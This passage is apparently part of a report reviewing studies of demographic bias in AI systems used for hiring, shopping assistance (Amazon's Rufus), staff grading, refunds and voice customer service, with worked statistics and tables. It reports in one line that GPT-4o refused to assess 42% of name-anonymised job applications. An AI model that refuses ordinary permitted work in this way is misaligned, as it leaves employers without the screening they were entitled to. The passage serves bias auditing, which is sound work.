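The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and sex completely and not to infer sex from the name. The average gap was still 0.14 points, and the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the finding that an instruction may fail in a fuller setting, though Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording. They also did not compare their prompt with a bare one or add a selectivity rule, so they can't show whether the Japanese context affected the gap. The models did not make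 a hiring decision, and a difference of 0.16 points would matter only to applicants close to a cut-off.

Software that replaced each name with a placeholder removed the gap, as expected, because the male and female versions were then identical. More surprisingly, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with placeholders. An employer that added this filter to make screening fairer could have ended up with a tool that often didn't work.

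Reassuring results in other recent tests don't rule out discrimination in deployment. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had no significant gap in the plain name-swap test by Gao and colleagues, but the models that Karvonen and Marks tested also had small race gaps until the researchers added the company's text. None of these 2026 experiments measures how adding such text changes a newer model's results, so they don't show whether current models react as strongly.

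### Why context might create a gap

A decision threshold may be part of the explanation. Suppose a model slightly favors Black applicants, but the prompt is so lenient that nearly everyone passes, so the preference changes few decisions. If the company's text makes the model stricter, more applicants fall near the threshold, where the preference can decide the outcome.

This can be made precise with the log-odds that Tamkin and colleagues used. If an identity cue always changes the log-odds of acceptance by a small amount δ, and the model accepts a share p of applicants, the gap is approximately

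δ × p × (1 − p).

For the same δ, the gap is about five times as large at an acceptance rate of 50% as at 95%, because it is roughly proportional to the acceptance rate times the rejection rate (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). A shop's gap could grow in the same way if it tested its agent under a generous refund policy and later told it to approve only clear-cut cases.

Acceptance rates fell in all seven models when Karvonen and Marks added Meta's text, so a threshold effect is plausible. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. If δ had stayed the same, Gemma-2's race gap would have risen from 0.5 to about 1.6 points, close to the actual 2.1. But Claude Sonnet 4's gap would have risen from 1.1 to only about 1.9 points, and it was actually 8.9. Mistral's would have been about 4 points, and it was actually 11.6. These predictions are imprecise because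 the small gaps in the simple version are imprecise, but stricter decisions alone probably don't explain the result. In most of the models, the preference itself seems to have become stronger.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o's greater leniency with reasoning would by itself have reduced its gap from 6.6 to about 4.4 points. The actual gap was 3.9, so reasoning may have made GPT-4o more lenient but no fairer. Gemini's gap, however, fell further than leniency would predict.

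Another possibility is that the model infers what the employer wants. Meta's careers page mentions bringing in people from varied backgrounds, and a model might interpret this as a request to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed that passage and retested the three commercial models. The gaps remained about as large, so the passage is an unlikely cause. But the prompt still named Meta, and a model may infer from the name what a large technology company looks for. The researchers also found gaps with text from Palantir and General Motors, but both texts contain language about diversity or inclusion. An invented company with a neutral description would be a better test.

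The company's text could also weaken the instruction against bias simply by surrounding it with other material. Claude 2.0 favoured women and people who weren't white until Tamkin and colleagues told it not to, so a newer model may have a similar preference that an instruction suppresses in a short prompt but not in a long one. Karvonen and Marks don't report a test with irrelevant text of the same length, which would help to check this. They also don't report a test without an instruction against bias, so we can't tell from their results whether the instructions reduced the preference for Black and female applicants or contributed to it.

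None of this explains why the models had such a preference to begin with. One possible cause is overcorrection in training, which Gao and colleagues favour. Tamkin and colleagues had already speculated about it, and about whether the people who rated the model's answers had unrepresentative views. Castleman and colleagues also see signs of overcorrection in their results.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The paper compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models by having them choose between two applicants for the same job. On average, post-training moved the models 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female applicants, which is the direction expected from overcorrection.

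However, a few models account for much of that shift. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 disfavoured Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and after post-training the gaps were close to zero. Training seems to have removed a bias in those two models without overshooting by much. The average shift on race is nearly zero when they are excluded. Nemotron Nano 3 looks more like a case of overcorrection, because its preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Overcorrection is unlikely to explain the most consistent change, which was in the treatment of older applicants. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to people over 45 compared with people under 35, and the average shift was 3.6 points.

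Results from Singapore are also evidence against the idea that models generally favor disadvantaged groups. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, résumés with cues for Chinese and white men tended to do best, while those for Malay and Indian women were often near the bottom. This may be because developers focused on the groups and names that feature in American debates about discrimination, but that is a guess.

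Bone and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and found almost no race gap after post-training. When Karvonen and Marks gave the same model Meta's text, it favoured Black applicants by 3.8 points. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, and neither gave a company's text to a base model. Doing so would show whether post-training makes a model react to the text in this way.

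## Written dialect and names in customer service

In the hiring tests, researchers controlled the whole application and changed a name or a hint about the applicant's background, but a shop's customers write their own messages, often not in standard English. An agent that isn't given a customer's name can still serve some groups worse if it handles their grammar poorly. In June 2025, Harvey and colleagues published a test of whether this happens with Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon offers to all its US customers.

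### How the Rufus audit worked

Rufus answers questions about products in Amazon's app and website. It combines a language model that Amazon built with a system that looks up product pages, customer reviews and other data. Because the model is Amazon's own, earlier tests of models such as GPT-4 reveal little about how Rufus handles dialect. The researchers typed their questions into the mobile app by hand, so they tested the same system that customers use. They used a new account and cleared the chat history after every question.

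The questions came from Amazon, which had published suggestions for what to ask, such as what to consider when buying running shoes. It later published questions that shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean. If a question referred to a particular product, the researchers searched for that type of product and picked one at random from the first page of results. This was a fairly lenient test, because an assistant ought to do well on questions that its maker recommends.

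The researchers then used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English according to the grammatical rules of other varieties. They converted the questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard version as a sixth variety. Since people often type carelessly, they also made four versions at different levels of formality. The first was unchanged, the second was all in lower case, the third also had no punctuation, and the fourth had typing errors as well. Each combination of variety and formality had 30 prompts, for a total of 720.

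Rufus gave the same reply whenever the researchers repeated a question, so they asked each one only once. They marked every reply by hand for two faults. They counted a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said that it lacked the information. They counted it as incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for questions about a particular product, if it failed to point to relevant text on the product page. In one incorrect reply, Rufus interpreted "olde TVs", a typo for "OLED TVs", as televisions with a vintage look. The markers could presumably see which variety each question was in, but these criteria depend much less on personal judgment than a rating of helpfulness does.

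Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to questions in Indian or Singaporean English than to questions in standard English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often in those two varieties and in African American English. Typing errors made this worse because Rufus was less able to work out the meaning of a mistyped question when it was in one of these dialects.

### A missing verb

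One pattern that stood out among the incorrect replies involved the zero copula, which is the omission of forms of "to be" where standard English requires them. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English can leave out these forms. On a jacket's page, the researchers asked "is this jacket machine washable?" and Rufus correctly gave the fabric and care instructions. When they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it replied with links to other jackets.

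| Question about a particular product | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?") | 108 | 6 | 6% |
| Without the verb ("This jacket machine washable?") | 36 | 25 | 69% |

*Results from Harvey and colleagues.*

In the 25 failures without the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering, likely because "this jacket machine washable" looks like a search query. If so, the problem may be in how the system chooses between answering and searching, and the underlying model might have understood the question. A test of the model alone could then have missed the failure.

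A test written in standard English would not have found this problem either, because its questions would all have included the verb, and Rufus would have answered about 94% of them correctly. Adding typing error removing punctuation would not have helped, since the verb would still have been there. Even a test with a realistic mix of customers could easily hide the problem in its average. If one question in ten lacked the verb, overall accuracy would be about 88%, even though Rufus would fail on most of the questions without it.

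The exact failure rate is uncertain. Each question appeared in 24 versions, so the 144 prompts in the table probably come from only about six questions, and versions of the same question are likely to succeed or fail together. A difference of 64 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the failure rate could be quite different for other products.

Harvey and colleagues expect that training Rufus to handle common patterns such as the zero copula could greatly improve its service to people who write in African American or Singaporean English. This training probably wouldn't help much with Indian English, in which the zero copula is not common, so something else must explain the poor results there.

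A shopper who gets a list of jackets can rephrase the question or read the product page, so the harm to any one person is small. The same fault could do more harm in the invented shop. If a customer wrote "This kettle broken" and the agent replied with kettles for sale, the customer might give up on the refund. Rufus was still in beta during the audit, and Amazon may have fixed the problem since.

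### Tweets, conversion software and real speakers

Harvey and colleagues used software to convert the audit's questions because they were dissatisfied with the text in earlier dialect tests, much of which came from Twitter. In a well-known 2024 example, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English. They asked the models to associate the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. The models linked the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

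Harvey and colleagues object that the two tweets in a pair differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions under instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, which also made the tweets more formal. They also removed many swear words, although their instructions were to keep all but one. In more than 10% of pairs, the original tweet contained more swearing than the standard version. Language models tend to respond more negatively to swearing, so some of the apparent bias against the dialect may be a reaction to profanity or informality.

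This is a strong objection to the size of the measured effect, but it doesn't show that models treat the dialects alike. Törnberg and Yang both found differences using other kinds of text. The objection also suggests a better design, which the Rufus audit used. Each variety appears at all four levels of formality, so the researchers could compare a carelessly typed question in African American English with an equally careless one in standard English.

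Tweets are also a poor substitute for messages to a shop. Asking a model to choose a criminal sentence for the writer of a tweet can reveal prejudice against people who write that way, but it doesn't show whether they would get a useful answer when asking a shop about a jacket.

Harvey and colleagues say the gold standard is to have people who speak the dialect write to the assistant themselves, but recruiting and paying enough speakers is expensive, especially for outside researchers. They instead used Multi-VALUE, a program based on an atlas of English in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in 51 varieties. The program always inserts a feature that is obligatory in the chosen variety, and inserts a rare one 30% of the time. Native speakers had checked its output for every variety in the audit except Singaporean English. Harvey and colleagues advise against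 having a language model write the dialect text, because models exaggerate dialect features and tend to imitate a group as an outsider would.

The software's atlas lists 76 features used at least occasionally in Appalachian English, but only 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many of the "Chicano English" questions were identical to the standard ones, while some of the Appalachian questions changed so much that the researchers discarded and regenerated them. The lack of a significant gap for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus serves its speakers equally well. The software also changes mainly grammar, so a test that relies on it will miss misunderstandings caused by vocabulary.

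Generated text also can't show how often customers write this way. Some people who leave out "is" in conversation may put it in when they write to a company. The 69% failure rate applies to questions without the verb, and the number of customers affected depends on how many send such questions.

Harvey and colleagues add that results from converted text are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, and that a claim about bias against its speakers requires text that people wrote. The distinction is sensible for a broad comparison of dialects. It matters less for the missing verb, since a real customer could well type "This jacket machine washable?", and Rufus would process it the same way whoever wrote it.

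### What a copy of the assistant could show

Typing 720 questions into a phone is slow, so an outside auditor can instead copy an assistant by giving a publicly available model the same instructions, and then test the copy automatically. Harvey and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and instructions that may have been those of Rufus, though they could not confirm it. They sent the copy 1,620 prompts, including several conversions of each question into each dialect.

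The copy had no access to product pages, so the researchers could only mark its replies as sure or unsure. Its labels matched those of the real Rufus on more than 90% of the prompts that both systems received. The copy also gave more unsure replies to prompts in minority dialects.

Agreement of 90% is less impressive if unsure replies are rare. Suppose that each system was unsure about 5% of prompts and that the two had nothing else in common. They would still agree on

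0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905,

or about 90% of prompts. A more informative figure would be how often the copy was unsure about the particular questions that made Rufus unsure.

The copy also couldn't have revealed the audit's main finding, because it had no product search to run by mistake. Harvey and colleagues describe Rufus as a poor candidate for copying because its model is private, and they recommend checking any copy against a small manual test of the real system. A copy may be more useful to the company that owns the assistant, which could change the model, the instructions or the search tool one at a time and see when the gap appears. For Rufus, that would show whether the trouble with the missing verb comes from the model or from the search.

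### Names and phrases in the grading of staff

Companies also use language models to grade customer service workers. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, whose accuracy results appear earlier, work at Observe.AI, which makes software for contact centres. In their experiment, models read call transcripts and answered 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. The identity cues were about the worker, so the experiment tests fairness to staff, not customers.

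In some versions of a transcript, the researchers changed only the worker's name and, when testing for gender, the pronouns, so that Michael became Priya. In others, they combined the new name with a short phrase, such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". They also varied how polite or formal the worker was, and added notes about the worker's past performance or the customer's status. Another language model checked that each version kept the original meaning, and people then audited the results.

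| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Worker's ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Worker's religion, by name only | 6.3% |
| Worker's gender, by name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Worker's politeness | 6.9% |
| Worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Worker's religion, by name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Customer's status | 9.6% |
| Worker's ethnicity, by name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

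*Averages over 18 models, from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues.*

The researchers also ran the original transcripts several times to measure how often verdicts changed when the details stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.3% of its verdicts on identical transcripts, compared with 5.4% when the details varied. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9.0% and about 10.9%, so most of its apparent unfairness may be random variation between runs.

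Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the changes, which seems right for most of them. But changing a worker's name altered about as many verdicts as changing the worker's politeness. Almost any edit might change a few borderline verdicts, whatever the new name signals. Swapping two names from the same group, such as John and Peter, would help separate the two explanations. A company would also need the paired gap to find out which workers are disadvantaged.

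Phrases had a larger effect than names alone. This may be partly because adding a phrase changes the transcript more than replacing a name. The checking model also rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion versions because their meaning had changed. Even so, ending a call with "God bless" doesn't make a worker's service any worse, and a grading system shouldn't score a greeting or an explanation differently because of it.

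The largest effect came from old coaching notes. A note such as "needs more empathy" could pass on earlier discrimination even though it isn't an identity cue. If a previous reviewer criticised a worker unfairly, the note may make the model more likely to find the same fault in the next call. A company could avoid this by leaving the notes out of the prompt.

The researchers also added instructions about fairness to the prompts of eight models. The share of changed verdicts fell in seven of them, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points, and rose by 0.3 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amazon's Nova Pro started at 9.9% and improved by 3.7 points, which would still leave more than 6% of its verdicts changing. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth trying, but a company would have to test again after adding it.

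### Discretion in a return policy

*DRIP-R*, the benchmark of ambiguous retail cases, shows how much discretion an ordinary return policy can leave to an agent. It is based on Amazon's public policy, which accepts returns of items in "unused condition" but does not define "unused" for each item. A shopper who wore a jacket around the house for ten minutes might reasonably expect a refund, but an agent might also reasonably refuse it.

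The benchmark contains 40 return requests, each of which depends on at least one ambiguity of this kind. Ten simulated customers make each request, for a total of 400 scenarios. The agent can give a full or partial refund, offer a gift card or a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a person. The customer can also give up. Four models acted as the agent, and another model played the customer.

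All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. When the researchers repeated some scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-OSS-120B did so only 28.6% of the time. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible in ten of the cases also disagreed substantially, so much of the uncertainty comes from the policy itself.

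DRIP-R does not test whether agents discriminate by identity. Its simulated customers differ in personality, style of speech, age, income and purchase history all at once, so comparing two of them can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The main analysis of customers concerns their personality. More extraverted and more neurotic customers got outcomes slightly more favourable to them relative to the company (correlations of 0.08 and 0.11), and more agreeable customers got slightly less favourable ones (−0.05). These correlations are tiny, and with only ten customers in the benchmark, one or two unusual ones could account for them.

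If the effect of personality is real, it could disadvantage a group even if the agent doesn't react to names or dialect. Suppose an agent gives more refunds to customers who insist, and people in one group are less inclined to insist. That group would get fewer refunds, but a test comparing matched customers who send identical messages would show no gap. A shop could check for this by testing whether its agent changes a decision when a customer complains again without offering new facts.

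A matched test needs cases where the agent has discretion because, as in the hiring experiments, a slight preference has the most effect when the decision could go either way. If a kettle arrives broken and the policy clearly promises a refund, the agent will probably refund the customer whether she is named Emily or Lakisha. A test of only such cases could find no gap in an agent that discriminates whenever the policy is vague. But vague cases also produce more random differences in outcome. GPT-4.1 would give two identical requests different outcomes about 30% of the time, so a single pair with different outcomes would not prove discrimination.

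A shop can also reduce the agent's discretion by giving it a definite rule for each ambiguity in the policy. When DRIP-R did this, the agent's score for following the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. DRIP-R did not measure whether the rules made the agent treat different groups more equally.

Another approach is to have the model extract the facts and let an ordinary program make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested this with nine models on short written cases. They changed details that shouldn't matter, including names, the prestige of a source and the wording of a fact, and counted how often the decision changed. Compared with letting the model decide, this approach reduced the rate of changed decisions in seven models, and the median reduction across all nine was 49%. In GPT-5.2, however, the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, which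 Basu and Chakraborty attribute to inconsistent extraction of the facts. A refund agent could have the same problem, because someone or something still has to judge whether the jacket is unused. If the model makes that judgement, the customer's name or dialect can influence it before the program applies any rule.

### No direct test of refunds by customer name

No published study appears to have given an AI agent matched refund or compensation requests that differ only in the customer's name, so the gap between Emily and Lakisha at the invented shop remains hypothetical. Morla and colleagues' name-swap test for agents covered hiring, lending and medical triage, but not customer service. Priest's experiment with complaints about financial companies measured monetary remedies, but it varied the writing style instead of the name. Tamkin and colleagues included refund approval among the topics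 of their 70 scenarios, but each scenario was a few lines of text with a yes-or-no question and did not involve an agent talking to a customer.

The nearest test comes from Basu and Chakraborty, who included customer service among ten areas of decision. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had to decide how urgently to escalate a customer's case, and the researchers swapped names or stated demographic details. Almost none of these decisions changed.

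This is mildly reassuring, but each model received only ten customer service pairs of this type. A model that changed its decision in one pair out of five would still have about an 11% chance of showing no change in ten. The roughly 110 pairs across all eleven models make a large problem common to all of them unlikely, but any one model could still have a large problem. The cases were also short summaries with a fixed choice of answers, so the models did not have to understand a customer's own words, ask for evidence or decide how much money to return.

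Across all ten areas, changing names or demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions. In a separate check, Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym, and about 5% of decisions changed. Because the identity changes altered fewer decisions than these trivial edits, there was no sign of a general effect of identity, though the 2.2% of decisions that changed could still slightly favor one group.

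A possible reason for the lack of refund tests is that hiring and lending have a long history of discrimination research and law, while a single refund seems too trivial to study. Companies may also have run unpublished tests. Either way, a shop can't use results from hiring instead, because a model's bias in one task is a poor guide to its bias in another.

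## Accent in voice agents and spoken assessments

If the shop also takes refund requests by telephone, its agent hears customers' accents as well as their words. A caller can lose a refund because of their accent in two ways. The agent may mishear the caller and, for example, look up the wrong order. Or it may hear every word correctly and still treat the caller differently because of the accent. Better speech recognition would solve only the first problem, so a tester needs to know which one caused a gap in refunds between accents.

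Both problems can also affect people who take spoken assessments. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies use AI to transcribe interview answers and score candidates, and that schools use it for oral reading tests. It also reports that the leading transcription programs get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers', though some of those errors may come from dialect rather than accent.

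### What a transcript removes

Many voice systems are a chain of three programs. The first turns speech into text, the second is a language model that writes a reply, and the third reads the reply aloud. The language model receives only the text, so an accent can affect the outcome only by causing transcription errors.

Newer models take in sound directly, so they keep cues that a transcript removes, such as accent, emotion and apparent gender (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Voice Behind the Words*). This can be useful, since a caller's tone may show that they are upset, but it also means a model can react to an accent even when it has understood every word.

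A tester can estimate how much mishearing contributes by running each case twice, once with the recording and once with an automatic transcript of it. Let A(x, a) be the outcome when the model hears request x in accent a, and T(x, a) the outcome when it reads the transcript. Then

E[A(x, a) − A(x, b)] = E[T(x, a) − T(x, b)] + R.

The first term on the right is the part of the gap that comes from transcription errors, and R is the rest. The split is approximate, because a model that processes the recording directly may recognize words the transcription program got wrong.

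A simpler check is to have the model transcribe the recordings and compare its word error rate across accents (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken). If the rates are similar, mishearing is an unlikely cause of any gap, but they often differ. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language. Human transcribers showed no such bias, so the problem was the software rather than the clarity of the speech.

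### Customer service by telephone

The most relevant test for the shop is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which gave voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI 278 customer service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. A language model played the caller, following instructions for each task, and speech software read its lines aloud in one of several voices. The agent succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state and told the caller what they needed to know, regardless of how pleasant the call was.

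GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% in realistic calls with other accents, background noise, interruptions and a patchy line. The voice agents did worse than GPT-5 even with clear speech partly because GPT-5 had time to reason before it answered. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54% of the tasks in text.

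To find out which difficulties mattered most, the researchers added them separately to the 114 shop tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With other accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

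*Share of shop tasks completed, from Ray and colleagues.*

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied widely between companies. xAI's agent lost 18 percentage points, or 38% of its score with American speech, while Google's lost only 1 point. xAI's agent scored slightly higher than Google's with American callers but 14 points lower with the mix of accents, so a shop that tested only with American voices could easily have chosen the wrong agent.

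The figures are rather uncertain, though. xAI's agent did better with all the difficulties together than with accents alone, which is probably chance, since noise and interruptions should not help. With 114 tasks, a difference of 9 points between two conditions could easily be random. OpenAI's loss of 11 points is borderline, and xAI's loss of 18 points is probably real.

The voices differed in speaking style and rhythm as well as accent. The results also average over several accents, so callers with one of them may have done much worse than the average in the table. Ray and colleagues call the accent findings "indicative rather than definitive", mainly because the voices were synthetic.

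### How a misheard name can block a refund

Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. The agent made that mistake in 77 calls and the simulated caller made it in the other 14. The reviewers attributed 26 of the agents' failures to mishearing and 29 to faulty reasoning, so perfect speech recognition would have prevented only some of the failures.

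The most common obstacle was authentication, in which the agent checks who is calling. The researchers had instructed every agent to ask callers to spell their names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the check failed. The agents still often got the spelling wrong, so they couldn't open the customer's account or do anything the customer had called about. In realistic calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

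When a voice agent asks callers to spell out an email address, a small difference in recognition accuracy between accents can lead to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the agent recognises each character correctly with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets an address of n characters right with probability qⁿ. If q is 0.99 for one accent and 0.97 for another, the agent would get a 20-character address right 82% of the time for the first and 54% for the second. A gap of 2 percentage points per character would become a gap of roughly 28 points for the whole address. The true effect may be smaller, because real agents can retry and their errors probably come in clusters.

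In the invented shop, the agent might tell Lakisha that it can't find her order and never consider her refund. The shop's records would show no refusal, because the agent made no decision. A tester who compared only approved and refused refunds would miss her case, so the comparison has to include every caller who asked for a refund.

Real callers may do worse than the simulated ones. Ray and colleagues note that their simulated callers had perfect memory and more patience than real people. A real caller may well hang up after spelling their name three times.

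*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents, including later models from OpenAI and Google than those in *τ-Voice*. The best, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49% of attempts across six areas, including banking, healthcare and city navigation. The tasks differ from those in *τ-Voice*, so the scores don't show how much voice agents have improved. Each scenario also has one fixed caller, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would have gone worse in another accent, or whether xAI's agent still has the weakness that Ray and colleagues found.

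### The same script in different accents

An accent has more opportunity to influence a model's judgement in a spoken assessment, because the model's whole task is to judge the speaker. In *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a study from the University of Washington, 52 people with five accents read identical scripts for job interviews and tests, and four models, including ones from Google and OpenAI, scored them. The models transcribed the speech accurately, but they gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, as Schlosser reported in *Accent bias* (2026).

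The transcription is accurate, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The scripts are identical, which rules out differences in wording or dialect. In a job interview, that leaves little to justify a lower score unless the job really requires a particular way of speaking.

A language test is a harder case because pronunciation may be part of what it should measure. An examiner could reasonably give a lower mark to someone who is difficult to understand. But a speaker can have a strong accent and still be easy to understand, and many Nigerians have spoken English since childhood. To find out whether a model penalises unclear speech or just unfamiliar speech, a tester could check how well human listeners understand the same recordings.

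Recordings of the same script still differ in speed, pauses and microphone quality. With 52 speakers and five accents, each accent has only about ten speakers, so a few slow readers or poor recordings could affect a group's average. The practical effect also depends on the size of the gap and the pass mark.

Speech recognition errors can also distort an assessment when a person makes the final judgement. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that such errors in subtitles lead to lower evaluations of both the speaker and the content. An interviewer who watches a recorded answer with garbled subtitles might therefore think less of the candidate because of the software's mistakes.

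### Equally polite, less helpful

Accents can also affect the quality of ordinary advice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues wrote 40 questions from eight everyday situations and made a second version of each with hesitations. Voice-cloning software read all 80 in twelve voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six accents. Three models that directly process audio each answered all 960 recordings, which gave 2,880 replies.

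A judge model compared the replies in pairs, without any information about the voices. On respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties, so a test that scored only politeness would have found almost no difference between accents. But replies to the Eastern European voices did worse on helpfulness than replies to every other accent, winning 142 comparisons, losing 192 and tying the rest.

Most of the unhelpful replies were vague rather than wrong. The lowest-scoring replies had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for high-scoring ones, and usually lacked specific advice. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* treats these low-effort replies as a difference in quality of service, separate from bias in the content of coherent replies.

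Speech recognition errors can't explain the whole difference. Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all six accents with similar accuracy, and both made their fewest errors with the Eastern European voices (5.8%). The third model, LFM2-Audio, had a word error rate of 57% for the Eastern European voices and 15% for the Southern British ones, partly because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. It also had the largest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points on a five-point scale, between the same two accents. Some of the overall result could therefore come from poor speech recognition in one small model.

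Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model, had the smallest gap between its scores for the best-served and worst-served accents, at 0.14 points. It produced only 4 of the 879 replies that were rated low for helpfulness.

The researchers also asked the models to name each speaker's accent. The models were right 19.4% of the time, barely better than guessing at random among six accents, and they answered "US English" in 95% of cases. Testers therefore can't assume that a model ignores an accent it can't name. The models may have been reacting to some feature of the accent that they couldn't label, or to the particular voices.

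### The judge model and the human raters

Whether the experiment found an accent gap depends on who judged the replies and how. When the judge model scored each reply separately, accent had no significant effect, but paired comparisons showed a significant disadvantage for the Eastern European voices. When the judge saw all six replies to a question and picked the best and the worst, the differences were again not significant.

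Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues then asked 18 people to do a similar task. They saw four replies at a time and chose the most and least helpful. The researchers analysed the choices with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses from pairs to longer rankings. It gives each accent a positive number, π, and the probability that people prefer a reply to accent i over a reply to accent j is

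π_i / (π_i + π_j).

| Speaker's accent | π | Preferred to the reply for a US accent | Word error rate, Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 0.249 | 55% | 8.0% |
| Mainstream US | 0.202 | n/a | 6.2% |
| Latin American | 0.157 | 44% | 7.3% |
| Southern British | 0.152 | 43% | 8.4% |
| Chinese | 0.126 | 38% | 7.1% |
| Eastern European | 0.114 | 36% | 5.8% |

*π and error rates from Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues. The percentages in the third column are calculated from π.*

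The human raters significantly preferred the replies to US voices over those to Chinese and Eastern European ones. The Indian voices got the best replies, and the Southern British voices did no better than the Latin American ones, so this doesn't look like a simple preference for native speakers.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to these differences than the judge model. That is plausible, but the statistics probably overstate its certainty. The 420 human rankings came from only 18 people, and each person's choices are likely to follow their own habits. The judge's paired result has a similar weakness because each reply appeared in five comparisons. The researchers also singled out the worst of six accents after seeing the scores, which makes that result less certain still.

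The two kinds of judge broadly agreed. In 44 sets of replies that both assessed, they picked the same worst reply 61% of the time and the same best reply 52% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier warning about judges that react to dialect doesn't apply here, since the judge saw only the models' replies. The larger problem was that the judge marked each reply separately on a five-point scale and put most of them in the middle, so its marks were too coarse. A tester who gets a reassuring result from marks like these should have people compare some of the replies directly.

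The disadvantage also seemed to depend on gender. The Eastern European woman's voice got the lowest average helpfulness score, 3.15, while the man's got about 3.53. The Southern British woman's voice got the highest, 3.62. Studies of human listeners have found a similar pattern. In an experiment described in a policy brief from the Australian National University, 153 listeners rated the employability of 30 speakers. Accent affected the scores of female speakers only, and those with non-Anglo accents scored below average.

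However, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so their result for "Eastern European women" describes only one woman's cloned voice. They partly acknowledge this when they say that accent, speaker and flaws in the synthetic speech can't be fully separated.

### Twelve models and five tasks

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using recordings of many real people. Its accent test used 406 speakers with six different first languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin, all reading the same paragraph. The paper repeated the test with a second set of recordings, in which 24 speakers with a partly different set of first languages each read the same 400 sentences.

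Twelve models took the recordings as input and did five tasks. They suggested hobbies for the speaker, wrote a story, profiled the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop, assessed them for a film role, and reviewed them as a job candidate. Another model then extracted details from the answers, such as the hobbies or the recommended pay. A person checked 2,280 of these details and agreed with 97.2% of them.

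The bias score measures how much the answers differ between groups. Let P_g(v) be the share of group g that gets answer v, and let P̄(v) be the average of those shares over all groups. The distance for each group is

½ Σ |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|,

added up over all the answers. Lin and colleagues average this over the groups and rescale it so that 0 means identical answers and 100 means no overlap. With two groups and two possible answers, the score is just the gap in percentage points. If a model suggests cooking to 70% of women and 30% of men, and hiking to everyone else, the score is 40.

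The highest score in the study was 46, for the hobbies that the model DeSTA suggested to men and women. With two groups, a score of 46 means that slightly more than half of the answers overlap, although the paper says that they barely do.

| Task | Accent score, 406 speakers | Accent score, 24 speakers | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 | 0.91 |
| Profile a luxury shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 | 0.76 |
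| Write a story | 9.9 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.36 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

*Scores are averages over twelve models, from Lin and colleagues. The correlations are calculated from their published scores.*

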